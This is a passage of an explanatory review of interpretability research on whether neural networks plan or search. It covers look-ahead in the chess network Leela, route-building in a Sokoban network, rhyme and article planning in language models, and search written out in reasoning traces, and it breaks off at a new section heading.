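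### Does Leela compare lines of play?

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these experiments to longer lines and to positions with two good moves. Leela's choice was also sensitive to its activity at the landing squares of the fifth and seventh moves. The evidence for the seventh move is weak, because a probe found its landing square only slightly more reliably in Leela than in a random network. Cruz thinks the seventh move is near the limit of how far Leela can look ahead.

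How Leela looks ahead depends on the type of position. The head L12H12 matters most when a piece moves to a square, the opponent captures it there, and the next move is to a different square. It responds to this pattern whether the pattern starts on the first move of the line or a later one. It also matters more in lines that end in checkmate, while another head in the same layer is more active in lines that don't. This looks more like a set of specialised mechanisms, reused at several distances, than a single general procedure for exploring moves.

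To look for comparisons between lines of play, Cruz found 609 puzzles in which Leela gave two first moves a probability of about one half each. These moves begin lines A and B. Disrupting the activity at the landing square of B's third move often made Leela more likely to play A's first move, and vice versa. When both lines fitted the pattern that the attention head L12H12 responds to, the head seemed to carry information back along each line separately.

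This is closer to search, because Leela represents two continuations and each affects the final choice. But the network's probabilities must add up to one, so anything that lowers the score of one move raises the probability of the other. The result shows that B's score depends on what would happen later in line B. It doesn't show that Leela compares the lines in any way beyond scoring each move.

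A newer Leela network, called BT4, also handles its candidate moves separately. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) replaced its feed-forward layers with transcoders and its attention layers with a similar substitute. For each of the network's top two moves in a position, they found the 100 features that most affected the move's probability. On average, only 7% of the features in either set belonged to both. This may be partly because the network is built to calculate each move's score from the squares the move starts and ends on.

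Lin and colleagues also examined a position in which White can give checkmate at once by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen. BT4 gave this move a probability of 28.8% and a quieter pawn capture 35.8%. One of its features marks squares that an enemy rook defends. When the researchers copied this feature's activity onto h7, the probability of the checkmate fell to 9.3%. When they removed a feature that registered White's pawn on g2, the probability rose to 90.6%. So the network evaluates the queen move by whether the opponent could answer it, but a pawn irrelevant to the checkmate can distort the result.

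On a generous reading, Leela performs a very shallow search in parallel, since it considers several candidate moves, scores them partly by their consequences, and chooses the one with the highest score. This reading is weakest on how the moves are evaluated. An image classifier also scores a thousand labels at once and picks the highest, which isn't normally called search. Leela could be different because it works out what follows each move. There is good evidence that it does this for a single line of play, but little evidence that it does so for two lines at once. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

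### Finding the winning move, then dropping it

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found many cases in which Leela doesn't play the first move of the best line, although we might expect it to if it finds that line by looking ahead. They adapted the logit lens to Leela to see which move it would choose if it stopped after any given layer.

In one puzzle with a checkmate in two moves, the early layers favoured captures, layer 9 favoured a check, and layer 12 favoured a quiet rook move. All of these moves would have lost, and only the final output favoured the correct knight sacrifice. This progression looks like a series of increasingly sophisticated heuristics.

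In other puzzles, which Sandmann and colleagues call forgotten puzzles, a middle layer favoured the winning move but a later layer replaced it. They found 8,648 of these using almost the same selection rules as Jenner and colleagues, except that they kept puzzles Leela failed in this way instead of ones it solved. Leela also had to give each of the player's later moves in the winning line a probability above 50% when shown the position where that move was due, so it could continue the line correctly once the first move had been played.

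Look-ahead itself seemed to work normally in these puzzles. The third move's landing square still had an unusually large effect, L12H12 still carried information back from it, and a probe could find that square up to 79% of the time, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the winning move still ranked first just before the last feed-forward layer.

The correct move in these puzzles was usually a check or a capture, and 87.3% of the winning lines involved a sacrifice. Leela most often replaced the correct move with a quiet one. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that Leela had learned a general preference for safe play, which is sensible in most games but wrong in these positions. To test this, they found the direction in Leela's activity that made it favour moves reducing the opponent's threats. When they pushed the activity the opposite way near the end of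 the network, Leela solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

Part of this improvement may arise because puzzles tend to reward attacking moves, so making any network more aggressive might help it solve them. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same steering led Leela to solve 62.4% of the forgotten ones, but also 34.4% of those for which no layer had found the solution. Leela newly solved 519 puzzles but failed 129 that it had previously solved. The larger effect on forgotten puzzles still supports the idea that caution was suppressing a solution Leela had already found.

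The last layer makes Leela a much better player overall, even though it drops some of these winning combinations. In a tournament between the moves favoured by different layers, the second-last layer had a rating of 1670 and the full network had a rating of 2268.

Forgotten puzzles also count against describing Leela as a searcher that chooses moves according to its evaluation of them. Leela has a second output that estimates the chance of winning from a position. Sandmann and colleagues ran it on the position after the correct move and on the position after the move Leela had chosen. In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, the estimate was better for the correct move. A program that compared the two estimates would therefore have picked the correct move almost every time, so Leela's single pass evidently doesn't make that comparison reliably.

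### Is the look-ahead a copy of search?

Leela's developers trained its network to imitate the results of tree search by an earlier version of the engine. For each position, the search explored many continuations and recorded how often it had tried each first move. The network learned to predict each move's share of these tries, which was larger for more promising moves. Its training data included these shares but none of the sequences that the search had examined.

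This is a nearly pure example of amortised optimisation. Miłosz and colleagues call the result a "distilled approximation" of the search rather than the search itself. Ruoss and colleagues' transformer is similar because it was trained on Stockfish's values, which also come from search.

Training a network this way strongly favours representing future moves, because they determine the results it has to predict. Leela's look-ahead may therefore be a compressed copy of some of what tree search does. Leela still learned the mechanism, since nobody programmed it to carry information from h4 to g6. But this doesn't show that a network would learn to look ahead without being trained on a search program's results.

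The forgotten puzzles probably arise because Leela generalised a preference for caution from ordinary positions to ones where it doesn't apply. The search used to train Leela was not at fault. When Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the puzzles, it gave the correct move an average of 93.1% of its visits, so Leela would have learned to prefer that move if these positions had appeared in training.

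Miłosz and colleagues argue that learning to imitate a search prepares a network poorly for playing without one, because the search's visit counts are only a rough guide to the best move for a player that can't search, and because a weaker player reaches different positions from those in the training games. They therefore trained a recent Leela network for about two thousand more steps, in which it played against itself without tree search and learned from the results. Its accuracy on 100,000 puzzles rose from 93.9% to 94.9%, and on checkmates in four moves from 77% to 81%, while its general playing strength stayed about the same or improved slightly. The original network had already ranked the solution second in 71% of the puzzles it failed.

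A copy of the network trained on puzzles alone made the largest gains at puzzles but lost roughly 260 rating points in ordinary play. Most studies of Leela's internal workings use puzzles, so their results may not describe how it plays the rest of the game.

### Plans in a Sokoban network

Networks that play Sokoban are a better test of whether look-ahead can develop without a search program to imitate. The player has to push four boxes onto four targets in a small grid with walls. Boxes can't be pulled, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. A good player therefore has to think about where a push will lead.

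The most studied network for this game is DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM). It learned by trial and error, from rewards. Its developers didn't give it a search program or a model of what each action does. Unlike a transformer, DRC is recurrent. It runs through its three layers three times before each action and keeps its state for the next action.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used a definition of planning close to the narrow definition of search. To count as planning, a network must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and let them influence its actions. The researchers trained probes to predict, for each square, whether the player would later step onto it and from which direction, and whether a box would be pushed off it and in which direction. The probes' predictions were far more accurate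 when based on the network's activity than on the board alone. When drawn as arrows on the board, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

To test whether these plans affect behaviour, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route and a long one. The network normally takes the short route. They added a "never step here" signal to its activity at squares on the short route, and a signal for the direction of travel at the start of the long route. When they did this in the third layer, the network took the long route and solved the level 98.8% of the time. In similar levels where they changed a box's route, they succeeded 80.6% of the time. With random signals of a similar size, the success rates were 27.8% and 4.1% respectively.

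The network's plans also improve when it has more time to compute before acting. When the researchers made it stand still for its first five steps, which gave it 15 extra runs through its layers, the probes' predictions of its future moves became steadily more accurate. Among versions of the network from different stages of training, those with more readable plans also solved more additional levels when given this extra time. A network that only reacted to the current board would gain little from waiting.

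The evidence that it evaluates its plans is less direct. In several examples, the arrows first showed an obvious route that would fail, then changed to a longer one that would work. Bush and colleagues interpret this as the network rejecting a bad plan, but the arrows alone don't show how it does so.

### How the Sokoban network builds a route

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the method from the parameters of another DRC network. Each layer's state consists of 32 grids, called channels, that line up with the board. The researchers found that 59 of the 96 channels, which they call path channels, represent future movement. For example, high activity at one square of a "box down" channel means the network plans to push a box down from that square.

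Erasing what the path channels had stored from the previous step reduced the network's success rate by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by only 10.5%. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still reduced it by 41.3%, so the number of channels alone doesn't explain the difference.

Suppose a box has to go two squares down and two squares right to reach a target. The network builds the route as follows:

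1. **Starting.** The network detects the box and the target, and activates path channels next to each of them.
2. **Extending.** Small sets of weights, which the network applies in the same way at every square, copy this activity to neighbouring squares. One set extends a route forwards from the box, and another extends a route backwards from the target. Other sets let a route turn a corner, but they are weaker, so the network tends to continue straight on when it can.
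3. **Pruning.** Walls and other obstacles produce negative activity. The same weights that extend a route also carry this negative activity back along it, which weakens the route and allows another to take its place.
4. **Choosing.** When two routes would push a box in different directions from the same square, each suppresses the other. The one with slightly stronger activity soon eliminates its rival.

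In a level where going down first and going right first were equally good, both routes were active at first, and one disappeared within a few steps. When the researchers removed the weights through which the two directions suppress each other, both routes remained active.

This is much better evidence of search than anything researchers have found in Leela. The network represents two candidate routes at once, their strengths change as it detects obstacles, and the stronger one determines the action. Taufeeque and colleagues changed the activity of the movement channels to make the network take a different action, and succeeded 88.1% of the time. They found the same kinds of weights in four other networks they had trained independently.

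The researchers had trained the network only on 10 × 10 boards, where routes are short. Based on their account of how it worked, they multiplied the route-extending weights by 1.4 so that activity could travel further without fading. The modified network solved a 40 × 40 level.

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimiser in the sense of Hubinger and colleagues. They regard the activity in the path channels as a learned measure of value, because targets strengthen a route and obstacles weaken it. It is debatable whether this amounts to an explicitly represented objective. The network lost 0.1 points for every step in training, so it should prefer short routes, but the activity in the path channels does not measure a route's length. The network usually chooses short routes because it extends all routes at the same speed and the short ones connect first. The researchers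 used this to make the network take the longer of two paths.

The preference for short routes is therefore part of the search procedure. The Sokoban network has no separate measure of length that an engineer could replace, so it lacks the reusable search module that Wentworth expected. It meets the narrow definition of search, but the case for calling it a mesa-optimiser is weaker.

The Sokoban network's recurrence also gives it an advantage over a single pass of a transformer, whose fixed depth limits how far it can extend a route. The Sokoban network can keep working on a plan while it carries out the first few moves. In *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026), recurrent Sokoban players did best with two to four layers per step, while players that kept no state between steps continued to benefit from more layers. Recurrence may not be essential, however, since Bush and colleagues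 also report evidence of planning in a Sokoban network without it.

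## Do language models plan the words they will write later?

Someone writing verse faces a milder version of a Sokoban player's problem, because each word limits what can follow and the last word has to rhyme.

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The model could have improvised, writing as far as "starving" and only then finding a word that made sense and rhymed with "grab it", or it could have planned, choosing "rabbit" first and writing a line that led to it. Next-token training might suggest that it improvised, but either method could produce the same couplet.

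### Why reading the future word is not enough

One test is to train a probe to predict the rhyming word at the end of a couplet from the network's activity at the line break. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, did this with models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. The rhyming word came about eight tokens after the line break on average. In ordinary text, a probe predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies. In couplets it did far better, and in the largest model of each family it also worked better at the line break than one token later.

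This could happen without planning. At the line break, the model might attend to the end of the first line and copy its sound, even if nothing later in the network uses that copy. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) object more generally, in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, that a probe could predict the future output of a model that only writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, even though such a model has no need to plan.

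They therefore define latent planning by two causal conditions. The first, forward planning, requires that the model have an internal representation of a word or concept that comes later than the next token, and that this representation cause the model to write it. The second, backward planning, requires that the same representation also cause the model to write words that prepare for the later one.

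Suppose a model completes "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin". It may already represent "Austin" when it reads "Texas", and erasing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later, which would satisfy the first condition. But the model would probably write "is" whatever the capital was, so it would not satisfy the second.

### A rabbit at the end of the line

Lindsey and colleagues expected to find that Claude 3.5 Haiku improvised. They used an attribution graph to trace the word "rabbit" back to the features that produced it, and found that several of the most important were active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. There, features for the final sound of "grab it" activated features for two candidate endings, "rabbit" and "habit". These candidate features then contributed to features at the end of the second line that promote "rabbit".

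To check the graph against the original model, the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features in that model and added a feature for "green" from another poem. They tried this at different positions, one at a time, and it changed the probability of the final word only at the line break. This is good evidence of forward planning, since the line break comes seven words before the rhyme.

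The researchers tested for backward planning by tracing what led the model to write "like". The "rabbit" features had promoted a group of features for comparisons, which helped to produce that word. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model instead chose wording that suited "habit", such as "His hunger was a powerful habit".

They then injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. One poem began "The silver moon casts its gentle light," and without an injection, the model's second line ended with "the peaceful night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green." This line doesn't rhyme with the first, but it differs from the original second line from the first word onward, and its earlier words lead up to "green".

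The 70% figure measures how well the model writes towards a word that researchers chose, not how often it chooses one itself. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. Their transcoder may have missed the features in the other poems, or the model may not always plan.

Another method gave a similar result in a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) uses the J-lens, which shows the words that a piece of internal activity tends to make a model say, immediately or later. After the line "The soldier marched into the night," the lens showed "fight" as the model began the second line, and the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." When the researchers replaced the direction for "fight" with the one for "light", the ending changed from "coming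 fight" to "morning light". The change from "coming" to "morning" matters because that word comes before the rhyme. But this is the paper's only example of a planned rhyme.

### "An" before "accountant"

Researchers outside Anthropic can't inspect the Claude models, so they have looked for planning in open ones. Hanna and Ameisen studied five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They began with planning over a much shorter distance, using prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural continuation is "an accountant", so the model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes the noun.

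All five models wrote "a" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it, but only the 14-billion-parameter model reached that level for "an". The two smallest always wrote "a", and the models in between improved gradually with size. These errors don't seem to come from not knowing the answer, since in a similar task about how many dogs were left, the smaller models could calculate the answer but still wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog".

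Attribution graphs showed features for the planned word, such as "accountant", activating other features that promote "an". To check that the models used these features, the researchers set them to zero on questions that a model had answered correctly, which made it less likely to write "an". On questions that a model had got wrong, they multiplied the same kind of features by five, and "an" became much more likely. Boosting randomly chosen features didn't help. Neither intervention had much effect when the right answer was "a", which the models tend to write by default.

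A simpler explanation is that the direction for "accountant" resembles the one that makes the model write "an". If so, boosting it would raise the score of "an" directly, without any reasoning back from the noun. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by holding all the other features fixed while they changed the planning features. The effects were much weaker, so a large part of the influence must pass through the intermediate features. The model might also treat "an accountant" as a single long word. This is less plausible for "there is 1 dog left", where the planning features also affected the verb.

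The threshold near 14 billion parameters isn't sharp. The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters had planning features too, and boosting those features worked almost as well. Far fewer of them were active when the models failed to write "an" than when the models wrote it.

In *What's the Plan?* (2026), Maar, Paperno and colleagues found signs of the same behaviour in much smaller models. They tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters on questions with answers like "an elephant" or "a whale". To make a steering vector, they averaged a model's activity over questions about one noun and subtracted its average over questions about a second. Adding this vector at a single position near the end of a question made the first noun more likely and the second less likely. In all 23 models, it also shifted the article to match the first noun.

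These results are compatible with the 14-billion-parameter threshold. Hanna and Ameisen measured whether a model chose the right article without help, whereas Maar and colleagues measured whether steering could shift its choice. Maar and colleagues also picked questions that small models could answer easily, and included two solved examples, "a bicycle" and "an airplane", in every prompt.

The steering vector might change only the article, which would then lead the model to a different noun. Maar and colleagues tested this possibility on a related task with Gemma3 27B. They told the model that 4 of 7 keys were lost and asked how many were left. It normally answered "Now there are 3". Steering it towards the answer "1" made it write "is" 93% of the time and "1" 58% of the time. When the researchers put "is" in the prompt without steering, the model never wrote "1". The vector must have changed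 the number as well as the verb, at least for this prompt.

### How far ahead do open models plan a rhyme?

Choosing "an" requires looking one word ahead, while rhyming a couplet can require looking a whole line ahead. Hanna and Ameisen gave the Qwen-3 models 985 opening lines of couplets to complete. The largest model produced an exact rhyme about 60% of the time.

The model's circuit suggested that it mostly improvised. There was little sign that it had selected an ending when it began the second line. Near the end of that line, features for "near the end of a line of poetry" became active and made the model attend back to the end of the first line. This brought the rhyme's sound into the second line, where it helped select the last word.

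The researchers then suppressed the features for the original sound at the end of the first line and boosted those for a different one. The larger models switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, which meets the first condition. The words leading up to the rhyme changed too, but these changes didn't seem to help the model reach it. While the steering was in place, the model was as likely to reach the new rhyme from its original wording as from its new wording.

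Maar and colleagues used a different test and came to a more positive conclusion about planning. They removed the last word from the second line of each couplet and asked the model to complete that line without seeing the first line. If the model had chosen its words to lead to a rhyme, the rest of the line should suggest that rhyme. In every model they tested, the new last word had the original rhyme more often than chance.

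Steering also changed these lines. Given a line ending in "a bird's wing", Gemma2 9B continued "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered with a vector for words that rhyme with "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Even without the first line, models completed steered lines with the new rhyme about as often as they completed unsteered lines with the original rhyme.

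In Hanna and Ameisen's test, the model still had the first line in its context and was still influenced by the steering, so it had a strong clue to the rhyme whatever the preceding words were. This may have hidden a small amount of preparation. The other test removes the first line, which makes such preparation easier to detect but doesn't show how early it began. A model could improvise most of a line and start preparing only when it reaches "in a golden".

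Other findings from both studies suggest that this preparation is often short. In Gemma2 9B, two attention heads carry much of the steering's effect from the end of the first line into the second. They attend to the same place throughout the second line, but usually affect the model's choice of words only near the end of that line. In some couplets written by the largest Qwen-3 model, Hanna and Ameisen found a feature for a specific word, such as "night", that became active shortly before the phrase "in the night". When they added features like this to ordinary stories, the larger models more often produced a whole phrase that fitted the word. But such features occurred in only a small minority of couplets, and the results depended heavily on how strong the steering was.

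The open models also seem to plan for a sound more readily than for a particular word. Maar and colleagues tried to make two models end a line with "night" rather than "light", or the reverse. This changed the chosen word's probability by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma3 27B, less than they could achieve by switching the rhyme. Claude 3.5 Haiku had separate features for "rabbit" and "habit", so it may plan more specifically.

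Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models learn to plan only after they have exhausted simpler ways to reduce their errors, because each kind of planning needs its own mechanism. They also point to the training method that Bachmann and Nagarajan criticised. If a model wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant" in training, its next input is still the correct word, "an", so it never has to continue from its own mistake. Models trained by reinforcement learning on their own output do have to continue from their mistakes, which may encourage more planning.

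### Where is the rhyme stored?

Claude 3.5 Haiku represented its planned rhyme at the line break. Ma and Rui tested whether 14 open models did the same. They used pairs of prompts that differed only in the last word of the first line, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line ending in "fear". They copied the model's activity at one position from the second prompt into the first, then checked whether the next line rhymed with "fear". In one successful case, the next line ended in "appear".

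The table shows how often this worked for four of the models when the researchers replaced the activity in every layer at once. Each figure comes from 100 lines based on five pairs of prompts.

| Model | Replacing activity at the rhyme word | Replacing activity at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

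Only Gemma-3-27B used information at the line break. In its early layers, replacing the activity at the rhyme word changed the rhyme. At around layer 30, this stopped changing the rhyme, and replacing the activity at the line break began to change it. Ma and Rui traced the transfer of information between the two positions to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. In the other 13 models, including those where the probe had worked well, changes at the line break had almost no effect.

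The rhyme-word results don't show whether a model plans a rhyme in advance or computes it only when it reaches the end of the line. Replacing "fright" with "fear" changes the sound that the model has to match, so any model that can rhyme should respond in either case. The line-break result is more interesting because it shows that Gemma-3-27B moves the rhyme information to the line break before it starts the new line. But Ma and Rui measured only the rhyme, so the line break could be holding a copy of the sound rather than a planned ending.

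Maar and colleagues had also found that steering at the line break worked well in Gemma3 27B, and in Gemma2 9B, which Ma and Rui didn't test. They then prevented later positions in Gemma3 27B from attending to the rhyme word, the line break or both. The model could still prepare for the rhyme and produce it when only one was blocked, but not when both were, so the line break is useful to this model but not essential.

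Gemma-3-27B uses the line break but the much larger Llama-3.1-70B doesn't, so size alone doesn't explain the difference. Ma and Rui leave open whether the cause is the models' design or their training.

### A replication in the wrong place

In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (April 2026), the independent researcher Jacopin appears to have replicated Anthropic's result in two much smaller open models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Jacopin suppressed features for the expected rhyme and added one for a different word, trying this at each position in the prompt. As in Claude 3.5 Haiku, this had a large effect at only one position, which Jacopin called the planning site.

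That position was the end of the prompt, immediately before the rhyme word. One prompt ended with "And found a hidden passage", leaving the model only the last word to write. Adding a feature there can push the model directly towards a word, whether or not it had planned anything.

A revised version in July acknowledged the difference and reported that the same intervention had no effect at the line break. It kept the finding that only one position mattered, but withdrew evidence that rhyme features were active there, because the software had recorded the network's activity at the wrong point.

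In September, *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) followed up with a more thorough test of four open models, with between 0.6 and 2.6 billion parameters, and six transcoders, in seven combinations. Every combination had one effective position, which was the last token of the prompt in six cases and the token before it in the seventh. The effect was large enough to change what the model would write in only two combinations, where the injected word reached probabilities of 0.48 and 0.85. Random features also had the most influence at the end of the prompt, though their effects were far smaller. The effective position may therefore show little more than where the next word is easiest to influence.

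These prompts left the models nothing to plan, so Jacopin also ended prompts at the line break and had the models write the whole next line. Adding a feature for "around" at the line break had a strong effect on the first word of the new line instead of the last. In one combination, 703 of 720 lines began with "Around", as in "Around the beach he soon found out." The rhyme didn't reliably change in any of the four combinations tested this way.

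In a final experiment, which used no transcoder, Jacopin took pairs of poems that were identical up to the line break except for the word that set the next rhyme. Replacing Gemma 2 2B's activity at the line break, in every layer, with activity from the other poem gave the new line the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 cases, compared with 4 without the replacement. The difference could easily be due to chance. The activity at the line break differed between the two poems, so it carried some information about the rhyme word, but the model made little or no use of that information when choosing the rhyme.

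Jacopin lists several limits on these results. The models were far smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku is likely to be. Only Gemma 2 2B rhymed reliably enough for the final experiment, which could not have detected an effect on fewer than about 1.4% of lines. Lindsey and colleagues found their features by tracing back from a particular word, whereas Jacopin looked for features that promote rhyming words, which may not be the ones that represent a plan. The features Jacopin suppressed were inactive at the effective position, so the experiments never removed an active plan.

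The models may be too small to plan a line, they may plan in a form these tools can't detect, or they may improvise. The final experiment is evidence against a hidden plan at the line break, but only in one model. Jacopin concludes that the tests did not recover Anthropic's mechanism, but does not claim to have refuted it. This is consistent with Ma and Rui's results, which showed no effect at the line break in any model with fewer than 27 billion parameters.

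### Is holding two candidate words a kind of search?

Claude 3.5 Haiku represented "rabbit" and "habit" at the same time, and suppressing one led it to write the other. Representing alternatives in this way is part of what a search in the narrow sense requires. The strength of each word's feature could serve as its score, much like the activity in the Sokoban network's path channels.

These studies give no evidence that the model evaluates the candidates by working out where they lead. Learned associations with the sound of "grab it" and the mention of a carrot could together make "rabbit" the stronger feature, and "rabbit" could then suggest a comparison in the same way. Every language model scores its whole vocabulary before choosing the next token, and Haiku may be doing something similar for a word it needs later. None of the studies reports "rabbit" losing strength because the model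 could find no good line leading to it, which would be the equivalent of a Sokoban route weakening at a wall. As with look-ahead in chess networks, using one future step is weaker evidence of search than comparing several.

The studies also do not point to the single planning module, serving many tasks, that Wentworth expected. In Gemma2 9B, the attention heads that carry rhymes contribute little to answering questions. Hanna and Ameisen think that models learn planning piece by piece, starting with common tasks where it reduces their errors most.

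The results on the "workspace" give more support to the idea of shared machinery. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* argues that a model keeps a small set of word-like representations that many of its circuits can use. In one experiment, the researchers replaced the direction for "France" with the one for "China" while the model answered questions about a country's capital, language and continent, and all three answers changed to the correct ones for China. Across 16 types of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, such replacements gave the expected answer in 76 of 192 trials, or in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the replacement.

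A general search procedure would need to keep its target where other parts of the network could use it, and a workspace could provide that place. The experiment with the couplet about the soldier resembles the test that Wentworth's view suggests, because the researchers replaced the target inside the network and the rest of the network then produced text leading to the new one. But the target "light" is a particular word, and a search needs a criterion for choosing between words.

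The same paper shows how a model can take several steps in this workspace without searching. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the top-ranked number in the J-lens was 21, then 42 some layers later, and finally 49. Each number was a step in a single calculation, so the model had no alternatives to compare.

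## Does writing out its reasoning turn a language model into a searcher?

A model soon runs out of layers if it must name the first move on a route without writing anything beforehand. Writing out its reasoning first avoids this limit, because each token it writes starts another forward pass. A 60-layer network that writes 1,000 tokens can run up to 60,000 layers in sequence, as long as the information that must pass from the last layer back to the first fits into the words it writes.

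Developers now train reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought, or trace, before they answer. A trace can contain an attempt, a check and a second attempt, so it can in principle contain a search.

### A search on paper

In the number game Countdown, the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, the player might have to make 34 from 4, 6 and 7.

| What the model writes | Part of the search |
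|---|---|
| 6 × 7 = 42, which leaves 42 and 4 | Candidate |
| 42 + 4 = 46, 42 − 4 = 38, 42 × 4 = 168, 42 ÷ 4 = 10.5. None of these is 34 | Evaluation |
| Go back to 4, 6 and 7 | Backtrack |
| 4 × 7 = 28, which leaves 28 and 6 | New candidate |
| 28 + 6 = 34 | Evaluation, which succeeds |

None of these lines requires much depth. The text records which branch failed and which numbers are still available, as a search program would in its memory.

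In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) used Countdown to test whether a model could learn to search from written searches. They generated 500,000 search traces using 12 simple strategies, which reached the target only about 57% of the time. They trained a transformer with 250 million parameters from scratch on these traces, and a second model on correct solutions alone, with no mistakes or backtracking. The model trained on searches solved 51% of new puzzles with four numbers, compared with 26% for the model trained on correct solutions.

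The first model did slightly worse than the average of the strategies it learned from, and did not closely copy any one of them. After further training that rewarded correct answers, the models solved 36% of the previously unsolved problems, including some that none of the 12 strategies could solve.

The traces spelled out each state, goal check and backtrack, but not the strategies' estimates of how promising each state was, so the network had to learn what to try next. One network both writes the search and guides it, unlike in AlphaGo, where a separate program runs the search.

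### Does reinforcement learning create search or select it?

Gandhi and colleagues trained their model on data that included backtracking. Developers of reasoning models usually rely on reinforcement learning, which can reward correct final answers without prescribing the steps. But ordinary text already contains examples of people noticing a mistake and starting again, so reinforcement learning might only make a model do more often what it had already learned from that text.

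Researchers can investigate whether reinforcement learning gives a model new solutions by measuring pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model without this training finds the same solutions given enough attempts, the training has probably just made them more likely. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, cite a study by Yue and colleagues in which reasoning and non-reasoning models converged on this measure. Their own tests gave a similar result on one mathematics benchmark when both kinds of model could write the same number of tokens, but the reasoning models kept an advantage on puzzles of medium difficulty.

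That advantage is only weak evidence that training created something new. One of the two comparisons tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without written thinking, so it measured the benefit of writing more than that of training.

A mathematical result from June 2026 shows more directly that reward can create a search. In *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied a small transformer that explores a hidden tree. At each node it can go down one of k branches or back up. Its input shows which node it has reached and whether that node is a dead end, the goal or neither, and it receives a reward only for reaching the goal. Its trainable parameters all start at zero.

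They proved that this network learns depth-first search. One attention head looks up which branches the network has already tried at the current node and lowers their scores. At a dead end, the other head raises the score for going back up, and elsewhere it lowers that score. Once the network has tried every branch at a node, the branches' scores are so low that going back up still scores highest.

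After initial training on trees one level deep, the network's success on deeper trees shrinks at least as fast as 1/k^(l−1), where l is the number of levels. After more training on trees with two levels, it succeeds on deeper ones, up to a maximum depth fixed in advance. In simulations where some branches led to the goal more often than others and taking longer reduced the reward, the network learned to try the likeliest branches first.

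The proof depends on generous assumptions. The environment labels every dead end, and an attempt ends without reward if the network repeats a branch. The vectors for different nodes don't overlap. The researchers also restricted what each head can attend to and froze most of the parameters in the second stage. A language model working on a puzzle in text usually has to recognise dead ends itself, and nothing stops it from repeating one. The proof therefore shows that training with reward can produce a search procedure from scratch under favourable conditions, but not that this happened in any particular reasoning model.

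### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

Shojaee and colleagues at Apple tested how well reasoning models perform as problems get harder. One of their four puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

On the easiest puzzles, models that answered directly did at least as well as reasoning models. Reasoning models did better at medium difficulty, but on hard puzzles the accuracy of both fell to nearly zero. As the puzzles approached that difficulty, the reasoning models also began to write less, although they were far below their output limit. Giving the models the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi hardly helped. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not learned a general way to solve such problems.

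Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the experiments were flawed. Some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution, because six or more pairs of people can't cross in a boat that holds three. Lawsen also argued that models were cutting long Tower of Hanoi answers short. At about ten tokens per move, a 64,000-token answer has room for only 12 or 13 disks. When Lawsen asked several models for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, they were usually right, though Lawsen ran only a few trials.

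The objection about River Crossing was correct, and Shojaee and colleagues dropped the cases with six or more pairs. They pointed out that most models failed even with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. The objection about length is weaker, because on the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, models typically made their first illegal move around move 40 of 255, well before they reached their output limit. The programs show that the models know the method, but not that they can carry it out. The puzzle is also a standard programming exercise, so a model could write the program largely from memory.

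*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the Tower of Hanoi, the model began to fail at around eight disks, even when asked for only a few moves at a time. On solvable River Crossing puzzles, it could get 100 pairs across in a boat for four, but had trouble with five pairs in a boat for three. The smaller puzzle requires more searching because it has very few solutions, whereas the larger one takes about 200 moves but has many.

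### What later models do on these puzzles

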